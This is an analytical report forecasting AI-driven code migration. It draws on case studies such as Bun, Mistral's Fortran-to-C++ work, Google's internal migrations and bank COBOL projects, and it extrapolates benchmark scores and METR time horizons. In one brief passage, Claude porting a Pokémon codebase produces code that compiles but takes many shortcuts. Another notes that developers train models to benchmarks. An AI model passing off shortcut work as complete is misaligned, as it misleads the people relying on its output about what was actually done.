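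The translation itself took three attempts. In the first, agents worked unattended for a week, one per Fortran routine. The C++ worked, but it kept Fortran's global variables and `GOTO`-style jumps, so Mistral rejected it as Fortran in C++ syntax. In the second, planner, coder, tester and reviewer agents worked together on each module. They wrote better code but eventually got stuck on bugs without a person to help. In the third, a person ran the agents on one module at a time, usually of fewer than 10,000 lines. A reservoir engineer approved each module's design before the agents wrote it, and a person reviewed the code before accepting it.

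Mistral doesn't report how long the migration took, how many people worked on it, or whether the operator now uses the C++ version. It also doesn't claim to have saved time, which is unusual for a vendor. The two failed attempts are the most useful part of the account. Someone who cared only about functional equivalence might have accepted the first attempt, so much of the human work went into getting C++ that people would want to maintain.

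### A COBOL compiler in three days

In May 2026 the software writer Martin Fowler reported that a group had copied the behaviour of the GNU COBOL compiler in about 70,000 lines of Rust in three days. The compiler is mostly written in C, so this was not a COBOL migration. The COBOL programs that people compile with it stay in COBOL.

In *Fragments*, Fowler (2026) reports hearing about the project at a retreat hosted by Mechanical Orchard, a company that modernizes legacy systems. The retreat's rules didn't allow Fowler to name the group. There are no published test results, and Fowler doesn't know how good the compiler's own tests are. The speed is believable, since 70,000 lines in three days is well below Bun's daily pace. But nobody outside the group can tell how complete the copy is, so the account is only anecdotal evidence.

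### Google's internal migrations

Google has published unusually detailed figures on its own migrations, though most of those migrations didn't involve a change of language. One project changed Google Ads ID numbers from 32 bits to 64, because a signed 32-bit number can't go above about 2.1 billion and Google was going to run out. Changing an ID means finding and checking all the code that uses it. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes how three developers did this for 39 IDs over twelve months. Conventional software located the code, a Gemini model edited it, and automatic checks discarded edits that didn't compile or that broke tests.

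The model produced 74% of the 595 code changes, but developers edited more than half of those before submitting them. They made the other 26% entirely by hand. For two large IDs, which account for nearly half of all the edits, Google also had to release the changes slowly and watch for problems, and the AI system didn't help with that. These results are now dated. For example, some files were too long for the model, a problem that later versions of Gemini have mostly overcome.

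Another project moved Google's software to machines with Arm processors. *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (Christopher, Crossan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 38,156 changes from this work, which had by then covered about 30,000 of more than 100,000 software packages. Only 1% of the changes were mainly to program code. Another 84% were to build and configuration files, and rule-based tools made most of those. An AI agent played a smaller part, and in a test it repaired 30% of 245 past problems. This is an extreme case, because compilers do the translating when only the processor changes, but it still shows that making the code run can be a small part of a migration. To check the results, another system gradually started programs on Arm machines and withdrew any that crashed or returned more errors than before.

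Google's largest reported speedup came from moving YouTube's machine-learning models from TensorFlow to JAX, a framework that requires a different program structure. Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration from TensorFlow to JAX*, compared how long experts needed to migrate a model by hand with how long they needed to review and fix code written by AI agents. Reviewing and fixing took about 2 hours instead of 16 for one model, and about 5 hours instead of 32 for a larger one.

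The paper's headline figure, a speedup of 6.4 to 8 times, comes from those two models. For small open-source models, experts estimated a speedup of only 1.7 times, because reading the AI's code takes some minimum time even on short jobs. Google also appears to have used finished human migrations of the two YouTube models to write the agents' instructions, so the agents may have had guidance based on the right answers. On six other models, an AI judge found between 59% and 95% of the required parts in the agents' code. Many of the migrated models weren't in production yet, so subtle errors could still turn up.

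### COBOL projects

GFT's *Modernizing Core Banking with Generative AI* (2026) gives the clearest account of a bank's COBOL migration. It describes an international bank with millions of lines of COBOL. GFT, the consultancy that ran the project, used rule-based tools to convert the COBOL to Java. Generative AI only sped up the work around the conversion, so the label "AI" can be misleading, and the project wouldn't count towards the use milestone.

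Amazon's cloud division, AWS, uses a similar mixture. In *Learnings from COBOL modernization in the real world*, Kalavade, who leads the AWS migration service, calls rule-based analysis the foundation and AI the accelerator. The post reports that the payments company Fiserv finished a mainframe project in 17 months instead of 29 or more. It also credits the service with making modernization 75% faster at Itaú, the Brazilian bank that Cognition presents as a success for Devin. The two vendors' claims about Itaú could both be true of different projects, but neither vendor gives enough detail to check.

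Other impressive figures measure something other than a completed migration. IBM's *Unravelling the past, rebuilding the future, with Bob* (2026) reports that a Croatian government IT provider worked "10x faster" on documentation and analysis, which come before a migration. Capco's *AI driven legacy modernization at scale* covers more than 2 million lines of COBOL. The consultancy merged duplicate functions into new services that are easy to test with in-memory databases, which are much simpler than a bank's live database.

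Microsoft (2025) was more open about the limits of its work with the bank-technology company Bankdata. The two companies built a set of agents to translate COBOL to Java and soon found that public COBOL samples were much simpler than real systems. Bankdata then provided one small module for testing. The main lesson of this experiment is that agents that do well on public COBOL may do worse on a bank's own code.

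Checking is also a problem in COBOL projects with incomplete data and documentation. *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration* (2026) tests a method for this on a program of 33,429 lines, about eight times as long as the one used for its predecessor. The method searches for repeatable runs of a stand-in version of the COBOL program and checks that the Java version agrees on them. The paper stresses that this doesn't guarantee the Java will behave the same in production.

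None of these accounts describes a large COBOL system that AI translated and a company now runs. Such systems may exist unreported, since banks rarely publish details of their software. Still, forecasters shouldn't assume that COBOL migrations will go as fast as Bun's did.

### What the savings are compared with

| Reported saving | Compared with | What the project recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Bun: 11 days instead of a year | Three engineers working by hand, as guessed by Sumner | Days and token cost with AI |
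| Ladybird: two weeks instead of months | Kling's estimate of working alone by hand | Approximate time with AI |
| Google's IDs: half the total time | Earlier manual migrations, from the developers' impressions | Changes and edits, but no working hours |
| Google's JAX models: 6.4 to 8 times faster | The same two models moved by hand | Approximate hours for both methods |
| Fiserv: 17 months instead of 29 or more | A schedule that nobody carried out | Length of the finished project |

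Only the JAX comparison has times for the same work done with and without AI. Google still measures time savings more carefully than most companies. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) counts a migration as a success only if AI saves at least half of the time for the whole job, including finding the code, reviewing the changes and releasing them. The saving on writing the code alone was always larger. For some unfinished projects, though, the researchers extrapolated the saving from engineers' estimates for a sample of changes.

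Ziftci and colleagues say their 50% figure comes from the impressions of developers who had helped to improve the tool, and there was no control group. Their one concrete figure for earlier work, about two years to migrate a single ID by hand, is a poor baseline because the IDs vary so much in size. Some took a few dozen character edits and others more than 20,000. Using that baseline would make AI look far better than the 50% figure does.

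Sumner says that the Bun team would never have spent a year on a manual rewrite and would have kept fixing bugs instead. In that case, AI made a new project possible, for $165,000 and several weeks of an expert's attention, rather than saving three years of engineers' time. If this is common, AI could greatly increase the number of migrations without reducing the total time people spend on them. Forecasters should therefore give more weight to the money and time a project took than to its claimed savings.

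Missing failures are probably a larger source of error than bad baselines. Suppose that ten teams each have a migration that would take 100 days by hand. With AI, four of them finish in 20 days. The other six give up after 20 days and then do the work by hand:

```
With AI:  4 × 20 + 6 × (20 + 100) = 800 days
By hand:  10 × 100               = 1,000 days
```

If only the successful teams write about it, every published account shows a saving of 80%. The real saving across all ten is 20%.

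Teams do describe failed attempts if a later one worked, as Mistral did. Similarly, the developer vjeux asked Claude to port a Pokémon codebase to Rust line by line and at first got thousands of lines that compiled but took many shortcuts. Accounts by teams that gave up for good are much harder to find. Plans announced in advance can help, because outsiders can later ask what became of them. PYMNTS's *2 Engineers, Unlimited Tokens and Cisco’s 98% Rewrite* (2026) describes one such plan, in which Cisco gave an engineer an unlimited AI budget to replace nearly all of its legacy code within two years. Silence from Cisco about the result through the end of 2028 would also be informative.

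### Controlled studies

Almost nobody has run a controlled study of AI help on migration. The closest is *MigMate* (2026), which tests a tool for replacing one Python library with another. Each participant did one replacement by hand and a different one with the tool, with up to 30 minutes for each. Half of them started with the tool. The researchers recorded the times but didn't check whether the new code was correct, so a shorter time doesn't necessarily mean a faster successful migration. Tasks this short also involve little of the testing and coordination that make real migrations slow.

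Two experiments on ordinary programming give conflicting results. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), the research group METR randomly decided whether developers could use AI on each task. The developers took about 20% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), the median time was 30.7% shorter for developers with AI than for those without. Other developers then extended the code without AI. Whether AI had helped write the original code made no significant difference, though the data were too noisy for a firm conclusion.

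Both experiments used tools that are now badly out of date, so their percentages can't be applied to current agents. The METR experiment is still relevant because its experienced developers were wrong about whether AI made them faster or slower. Google's 50% and Kling's "multiple months" could therefore be wrong by a lot too.

### What the successful projects had in common

| Project | Tests at the start | Running original | New design |
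|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | Very extensive | Yes | Copies the old one closely |
| Ladybird | Very extensive | Yes, side by side with the new version | Copies the old one closely |
| Fortran simulator | None | Yes | Reorganized for C++ |
| Google's IDs | Extensive | Yes | Unchanged |
| Google's JAX models | Few that the team could reuse | Yes | Reorganized for JAX |

In all five projects, the original program could still be run. That seems to matter more than having existing tests, because a team can create tests from a running program's outputs, as Mistral did. Existing tests mainly save time. Bun already had them, so its agents could start repairing failures as soon as the translated code ran, while Mistral's team had to build comparison tools and ask engineers which values to compare.

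A running original is less useful for checking the new version if the two have different structures. Nikolov and colleagues had hoped to run each TensorFlow model and its JAX version on the same inputs and compare the outputs. They found that setting this up could be as hard as the migration itself, and that small numerical differences didn't always mean an error. They mostly used checklists instead, which show whether parts are missing but not whether they work correctly.

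The fastest projects gave agents very little freedom to improve the design. Bun and Ladybird copied the structure of the old code, even where it looked odd in Rust, and left the cleanup for later. Reviewers could then compare the two versions almost line by line. Fowler reports that his colleagues used to look down on direct copies, partly because old systems are full of features that nobody uses. But an attendee at the retreat who does a lot of this work now thinks a direct copy should always come first, since it takes little work with AI and the code is easier to improve once it is on a modern platform.

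This advice fits Bun better than it fits a bank. Zig and Rust are similar enough that Bun's developers could read the new code immediately, and they already knew the old code well. Gergely's conditions for repeating Bun's success include a motivated engineer with that knowledge, a very strong test suite and a large token budget. Reviewers need some of the same knowledge even for simple upgrades. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) summarizes a study in which developers moving code from Java 8 to Java 17 treated the AI as a junior teammate whose work they had to check.

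At a bank, few people may still know the old code, and a direct copy would be as hard to read as the output of a rule-based translator. If the bank wants a better design, it can no longer compare the new code with the old line by line, and it needs people who know the business to approve the new structure, as the reservoir engineers did for Mistral. Agents can write either version in days, but the bank still has to find those people and give them time to review the design.

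## Extrapolating benchmark scores

Finished migrations are too few and too different to plot as a trend. Benchmark scores are easier to extrapolate because every new model is tested on the same tasks. The obvious method, drawing a straight line through past scores, eventually predicts scores above 100%. For example, OpenAI's flagship models gained about 33 points on version 1.0 of Vals AI's benchmark between March and September 2026. At that pace, they would reach 100% around the start of March 2027 and 105% a month later.

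### Why forecasters use an S-shaped curve

Forecasters usually fit a logistic curve instead. It starts nearly flat, climbs fastest around 50% and flattens again as it approaches 100%. This suits a benchmark with a few easy tests, many of middling difficulty and a few very hard ones. To fit the curve, the forecaster converts each score *p* into its logit:

```
logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))
```

The logit of a score is 0 at 50%, about 1 at 73%, about 2 at 88%, 2.94 at 95% and 4.60 at 99%. If the logit grows by the same amount each month, a score takes about as long to rise from 88% to 95% as from 50% to 73%.

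Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* explains where such a curve could come from. It gives each model a single capability number, much like a chess rating, and gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. With capability *C*, difficulty *D* and slope *a*, the logistic version is:

```
p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))
logit(p) = a(C − D)
```

Under this formula, the logit rises steadily with release date if capability does. The formula doesn't explain why capability should rise steadily, which is an observation about the past. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* (2023) found a fairly smooth S-curve when it compared scores with the computing power used in training, across 36 model sizes. Release date is a cruder measure than computing power because it also reflects better training methods and everything else that changed over the same period.

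*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) also provides some evidence for using logits. It compares six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on its harder successor. In logits, a gain on the old test matched a gain of about the same size on the new one (the ratio was 0.98). In raw percentages, the ratio was 1.31. Six models are too few to establish much, but the result is consistent with logits being the better scale.

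### A worked example

Four OpenAI flagships have scores on Vals AI's version 1.0. Their release dates come from Nolan's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work* (2026), OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

| Model | First release in 2026 | Months since GPT-5.4 | Score | Logit |
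|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 5 | 0 | 34.98% | −0.62 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23 | 1.6 | 45.16% | −0.19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 26 | 3.7 | 52.92% | 0.12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | 6.0 | 67.74% | 0.74 |

The simplest estimate of the slope uses only the first and last models:

```
slope         = (0.74 + 0.62) / 6.0   ≈ 0.23 per month
months to 95% = (2.94 − 0.74) / 0.23  ≈ 10
months to 99% = (4.60 − 0.74) / 0.23  ≈ 17
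```

With Astra's release as the starting date, the extrapolated score reaches 95% in June or July 2027 and 99% around the start of February 2028. The rise from 95% to 99% takes about seven months, longer than the climb from 35% to 68%.

### How far the dates can move

The trend is weak because it rests on four points. The slope was 0.15 a month between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.28 between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. An ordinary regression through all four points gives a slope of 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.14 to 0.30. Slopes in that range put a score of 95% between March 2027 and February 2028, and a score of 99% between September 2027 and February 2029. These ranges assume that the trend is straight in logits and that there are no other sources of error.

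Forecasters also have to choose which release dates to use. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited group on June 26, but the site LLM Reference gives July 9 as the general release. Using the July date changes the forecast little, while choosing different models changes it more. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol came out after Astra but scored only 65.12% because it is a cheaper model. Adding it as the newest point would make the trend line flatter.

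In the one small test so far, the line predicted a score of about 76% by October 29, when Vals AI last updated the table, but the best model from any company had scored 69.83%. Scores jump when new flagship models come out, so eight weeks of slow progress isn't strong evidence of a slowdown.

A more serious problem with the average is that the COBOL quarter of the score seems to be capped at about 70%. All four OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4, had already reached that level, so their entire improvement came from the other three quarters, which are translations between modern languages. Their scores on those were 23.8%, 36.9%, 47.2% and 67.5%. The same two-point calculation on these scores gives a slope of 0.32 a month and predicts 95% in April 2027 and 99% in September 2027.

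If COBOL stays at 70%, the overall score can't get above about 92.5%. So the first calculation gave a date for a score that probably no model, however good, could reach on that version. A forecaster can't see this limit from the four overall scores and has to look at the parts separately.

### When the benchmark changes

New models won't settle this forecast because Vals AI has moved to version 1.1 of the benchmark, on which GPT-6 Astra scores 80.58% instead of 67.74%. In logits, the same model's score rises from 0.74 to 1.42, equivalent to three months of progress at the slope above. Restarting the line from 80.58% with the same slope moves the forecast date for reaching 95% from June or July 2027 to March 2027.

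Up to 7.5 of the 13 extra points could come from repairing the COBOL tests. The rest must come from the new harness and the other revised tests, and there is no reason to expect every model to gain equally from these changes. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* shows how uneven such gains can be. On this benchmark of software repairs, GPT-5.4 solved 50.5% of tasks in a plain command-line harness and 54.7% in OpenAI's harness, Codex, while OpenAI reported 57.7%. Switching to Codex raised the smallest GPT-5.4 model's score by almost 15 points. But Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in the plain harness, higher than the 53.4% that Anthropic had reported.

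This makes it risky to just add a fixed correction to old scores. If weak models gain more from a new harness than strong ones, the slope changes too. The proper solution is to run many of the same models on both versions and estimate how the two sets of scores are related. Costa calculates that a good chance of detecting a 10% change in slope requires roughly 23 to 31 shared models. With six or seven, only changes of about 25% can be detected reliably. Vals AI tested 79 models on version 1.0, so rerunning about a third of them would be enough by this estimate, at least if they covered the whole range of scores.

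Until then, forecasters should name the benchmark version and harness in the forecast, as in "95% on version 1.1 in the Pi harness", so that others can check it.

### Ties, ceilings and faulty tests

Benchmarks can also become saturated, which *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines as the top models being statistically tied and close to the highest score that seems achievable. The paper examined 60 text benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, with older ones more likely to be. Keeping the test data private didn't seem to prevent saturation, but only four of the 60 had private data, so this is weak evidence about benchmarks like Vals AI's.

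Their measure compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the uncertainty in that gap:

```
R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference
saturation index = e^(−R²)
```

On version 1.0, the gap is 69.83 − 65.12 = 4.71 points. With the 130 translation tasks as the test items, the study's default settings give an index of about 0.94, which counts as very high. Those settings are very cautious because they treat the 130 items as only about 11. Using all 130 gives about 0.52, which is moderate. The top five are statistically tied either way. Because their scores are around 68% and not near 100%, Akhtar and colleagues would probably call this stagnation, and the scores of better models could differ clearly again. Given the tie, a forecaster shouldn't read much into which company leads by two points in a given month.

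Faulty tests create a ceiling below 100%. If the highest possible score is *c*, the forecaster should replace the ordinary logit with:

```
ln(p / (c − p))
```

If 5% of the tests for modern languages are impossible to pass, the ceiling *c* is 95%. The forecast for reaching 90% then moves from January to March 2027, and the forecast for 94% moves from March to August. The curve approaches 95% but never reaches it. Early scores barely help to distinguish the two cases, because the curves look almost the same until they get close to the ceiling. The only good way to find the ceiling is to inspect the tests that every model fails.

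Developers can also raise a score by training for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that some people at AI companies have the job of raising scores on SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of software repair tasks. Code translation is unusually easy to train for because any open-source program can become an exercise, with the original used to check the translation. Hidden tests prevent a model from memorizing the answers but don't stop its developer from training it on thousands of similar programs.

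Some of that practice will make models better at real migrations, especially of small command-line programs. The rest won't help at a bank with odd data formats and no tests, and the score doesn't separate the two kinds of gain. The slope of 0.23 is therefore more likely to be too high than too low for the bank.

### Extrapolating full reproduction

The same method cannot be used for full reproduction, because all four OpenAI models score zero on that measure in Vals AI's analysis. The logit of zero is minus infinity, so the scores have no slope to extrapolate.

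One could instead put an upper bound on Astra's true success rate. By the 3/*n* rule, zero successes in 120 tasks are consistent with any rate up to about 2.5%. If the rate starts at 2.5% and rises with the slope of 0.23 taken from the average score, Astra's successors would reach 95% in early 2029. If it starts at 0.1%, which fits the data just as well, they would reach it in spring 2030. Both dates depend on a slope from a different measure, and nobody knows whether it applies here. The 2.5% bound is also too low, because the 120 tasks are only 30 programs, each translated into four languages.

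There is a reason to expect a sudden rise. With 200 independent tests per program, small gains near the top make a huge difference:

| Average pass rate | Chance of passing all 200 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.004% |
| 99% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 82% |

On the logistic line, the average pass rate takes about ten months to go from 99% to 99.9%. If failures were independent, the share of programs fully reproduced would stay near zero until 2028 and then rise sharply within a year, even though the underlying ability had improved steadily throughout. But failures cluster, so the rise should start earlier and be more gradual. Claude Fable 5 already fully reproduces 5% of the programs even though its average pass rate is only 60%, which would be practically impossible if failures were independent.

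Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found a related problem in multiple-choice tests, where the steps that turn a model's raw probabilities into a final score make the score harder to predict from the model's scale. For migration, forecasters would do better to track intermediate measures, such as the share of programs that pass 90% or 99% of their tests, which should start improving long before the rate of full reproduction does.

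### The price of a given score

The Vals AI tables also show what each result costs, and here the trend is steeper.

| Model | First release in 2026 | Score | Cost per test | Tokens per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April 23 | 45.16% | $6.44 | 8.1 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 26 | 52.92% | $24.54 | 35.3 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | 67.74% | $44.36 | 19.2 million |
| GPT-6 Luna | September 22 | 42.55% | $0.60 | 34.7 million |
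| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 29 | 65.12% | $6.51 | 19.4 million |

About three months after GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 12 points higher for roughly a quarter of the cost. The saving has two parts of similar size. The newer model used 45% fewer tokens, and each token cost about half as much on average. ("Test" here means one translation task.)

Part of the fall comes from lower list prices. GPT-5.6 Sol launched at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. According to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a promotion in August lowered these prices to $4 and $20. If Vals AI paid the launch price, the promotion alone would have cut the $24.54 to between $16 and $20, with no change in model or score. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* lists the newer model at $2 and $10, and at $0.10 for cached input, which is text the model has already processed.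 Agents send the same code and instructions to the model repeatedly, so most of their tokens are probably cached and the cached price matters a lot. Franzen (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* that OpenAI attributes its September price cuts to improvements in caching and in how it runs the models.

Prices are best compared between models with similar scores. GPT-5.5 scored 45.16% at $6.44 per test. By late October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 45.62% at $0.94 per test, about a seventh of the price. GPT-6 Luna cost less than a tenth as much as GPT-5.5 but scored almost three percentage points lower.

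Achieving the best available score has not become cheaper. Among OpenAI's flagships, the cost per test rose from $6.44 for GPT-5.5 to $44.36 for Astra, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, at the top of the table, cost $46.40. A forecast of falling prices therefore has to specify the score it applies to. Extrapolating an annual rate from a few months of price cuts is also risky, because companies can end promotions or raise prices.

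Lower prices matter most for very large systems. At the 31 cents per line that Bun's rewrite cost, translating Bank of New York Mellon's 343 million lines of COBOL would take about $106 million in tokens. A price drop like the one from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol would cut that to about $28 million. COBOL may well cost more per line than Zig, so these figures are too rough to budget from, but a bank could decide to attempt the translation at the lower price and not at the higher one. A team could also spend the savings on more attempts and more checking.

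### How well such forecasts have done

People have extrapolated language-model benchmarks for years. The author of *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* did it in 2020, based on the size of the models, and later went back to check the predictions against new results. The most useful recent record comes from a survey in which 421 people predicted AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results:

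| Benchmark | Best score at the start, including OpenAI's o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On a fifth benchmark, RE-Bench, which covers machine-learning research and isn't scored in percentages, the forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* calls the benchmark forecasts "about right" overall.

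The forecasts were more accurate in percentage points than in timing. The SWE-bench Verified forecast was only seven points too high, but in logits the actual rise from o3's score was about half the predicted rise. On Cybench, the actual rise was almost twice the predicted one. So even when a forecast for the end of the year looks close, the date it implies for reaching a given score can be wrong by many months. This matters for migration, where the question is usually when AI will reach a given score.

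Forecasts for Cybench and SWE-bench Verified missed for different reasons. Epoch AI thinks many people got Cybench wrong partly because they reasoned that the test was hard instead of extrapolating the existing trend. A simple fitted curve might have done better. On SWE-bench Verified, many expected scores to keep rising quickly until they neared a ceiling of about 90%, but the best score stopped at 80.9%. Faulty tasks alone don't explain the gap, because Epoch AI puts their share at 5 to 10% and found that 87% of the tasks had been solved by at least one model in its own runs.

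These forecasters had followed AI closely and were predicting well-known benchmarks one year ahead. Code translation has a much shorter record, and its main benchmark has already changed versions. A range of several months either side of mid-2027 would be reasonable for 95% on a fixed version, and the range should be wider for 99%. In the same survey, the forecasters predicted test scores fairly well but underestimated how much customers would pay for the models. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion.

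## Extrapolating the length of task that AI can complete

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research group METR, proposed measuring AI models by their time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. This measure is appealing because, unlike a test score, it has no maximum. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for 27 hours.

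### How METR measures a time horizon

The suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that contractors with about five years of experience do the tasks as fast as they can, and METR measures each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. An agent then attempts each task six times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.

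For each model, METR fits a curve to these results:

```
ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t)
```

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the time the task takes a human. A more capable model has a higher *α*, and *β* sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When *p* is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). The 80% horizon is the shorter time at which the left side equals ln 4, or about 1.39.

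For example, *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) uses a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. These figures imply a *β* of about 0.56, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by 43%. On this curve, the model completes 91% of one-hour tasks, 36% of 35-hour tasks and 14% of tasks that take a working month.

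### From one hour to 27

Most of the estimates below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the last row is from METR's latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
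| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | Above METR's reliable range |
| Best public models, new tasks | November 2026 | up to 27 hours | – |

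In March 2025 METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its November 2026 report puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The seven-month figure is an average that includes the slower early years, so the difference doesn't show that progress suddenly became twice as fast. The January update already gave a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

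The measured doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR added and replaced tasks for that update, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two estimates used mostly the same models. The estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR considers the new suite better, and it probably is, but part of the apparent acceleration comes from the change in tasks.

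An increase from one hour to 27 hours over the 20 months between the two METR reports is 4.75 doublings, or roughly one every 4.2 months, slightly slower than one every 3.6 months. Malo and colleagues estimate almost the same pace from the older suite, with a doubling time of 129 days (about 4.2 months) and a 95% interval of 102 to 154 days.

The time horizons are less certain than how fast they are growing. In the January suite, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the human times in the November suite are mostly estimates too. The title also overstates the amount of work, since 27 hours is about three and a half working days.

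*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to see how much errors in the human task times matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if METR's contractors were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as individual people differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. This would shift a forecast by only about four months at the current pace, because a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings.

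### Projecting to a working month and a working year

Malo and colleagues count a working month as 167 hours and a working year as 2,000. Starting from 27 hours:

```
log2(167 / 27)   = 2.63 doublings × 3.6 months ≈ 9.5 months
log2(2,000 / 27) = 6.21 doublings × 3.6 months ≈ 22 months
```

The dates depend heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | 50% success on a one-month task | 50% success on a one-year task |
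|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | September 2027 | About October 2028 |
| 129 days (Malo and colleagues) | October 2027 | January 2029 |
| 7 months (METR, March 2025) | About June 2028 | July 2030 |

If the time horizon doubled every seven months, AI would reach one-year tasks in 43 months instead of 22. Early in 2026, the LessWrong post *metr time horizons now 10x year* estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. It attributed this pace to companies rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, and predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once that training took up a sizable share of their computing budgets. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet. If the pace fell to seven months per doubling as soon as models reached one-month tasks, they would reach one-year tasks around October 2029.

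The one-year projection also assumes that the curve METR fitted to tasks of up to about 30 hours holds for tasks 70 times as long. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why it should. AI's success rate might fall more steeply at some task lengths, or hardly at all.

A bank would also want a success rate above 50%. If the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same for the newest models as for Mythos Preview, a 27-hour horizon at 50% corresponds to 4.8 hours at 80%. Reaching 167 hours at 80% would then take 5.1 doublings, or about 18 months, which moves the forecast from September 2027 to June 2028.

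Even this may be optimistic. METR says the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, but the gap between the two horizons seems to have widened. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they were about 55 and 20 minutes on METR's first suite, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). By Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon had grown 19-fold, to 17.4 hours, and the 80% horizon only ninefold. The widening could be noise, because the comparison uses two suites and 17.4 hours is beyond the range METR considers reliable. If it isn't, forecasts based on the 50% horizon are too early for anyone who needs reliability.

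### How long is a migration?

Agents rewrote Bun in May 2026, although the task was far longer than these measurements suggest AI could complete. Sumner guessed that the rewrite would have taken three engineers a year by hand, or about 6,000 hours. That is about 350 times METR's longest measured horizon at the time, which was 17.4 hours.

METR's definition of a task explains most of this. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them in parallel. METR counts a task as long only if it can't be split up so easily, such as debugging a system where each fix exposes a new problem. Divided across Bun's 1,448 files, the manual work averages about four hours per file. That is between Mythos Preview's 80% and 50% time horizons, and Bun's tests could catch many of the failures.

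The same reasoning gives a rough forecast for Bank of New York Mellon. Sumner's guess implies that people translate about 89 lines an hour:

```
343,000,000 lines / 112,500 programs ≈ 3,050 lines per program
3,050 lines / 89 lines per hour      ≈ 34 hours per program
```

The whole job would take people almost four million hours, but the average program would take 34 hours, only slightly more than today's longest horizon. With Mythos Preview's *β*, a model with a 27-hour horizon would translate about 45% of such programs correctly. Its successors would reach 80% in about ten months and 99% in about 31 months, around June 2029.

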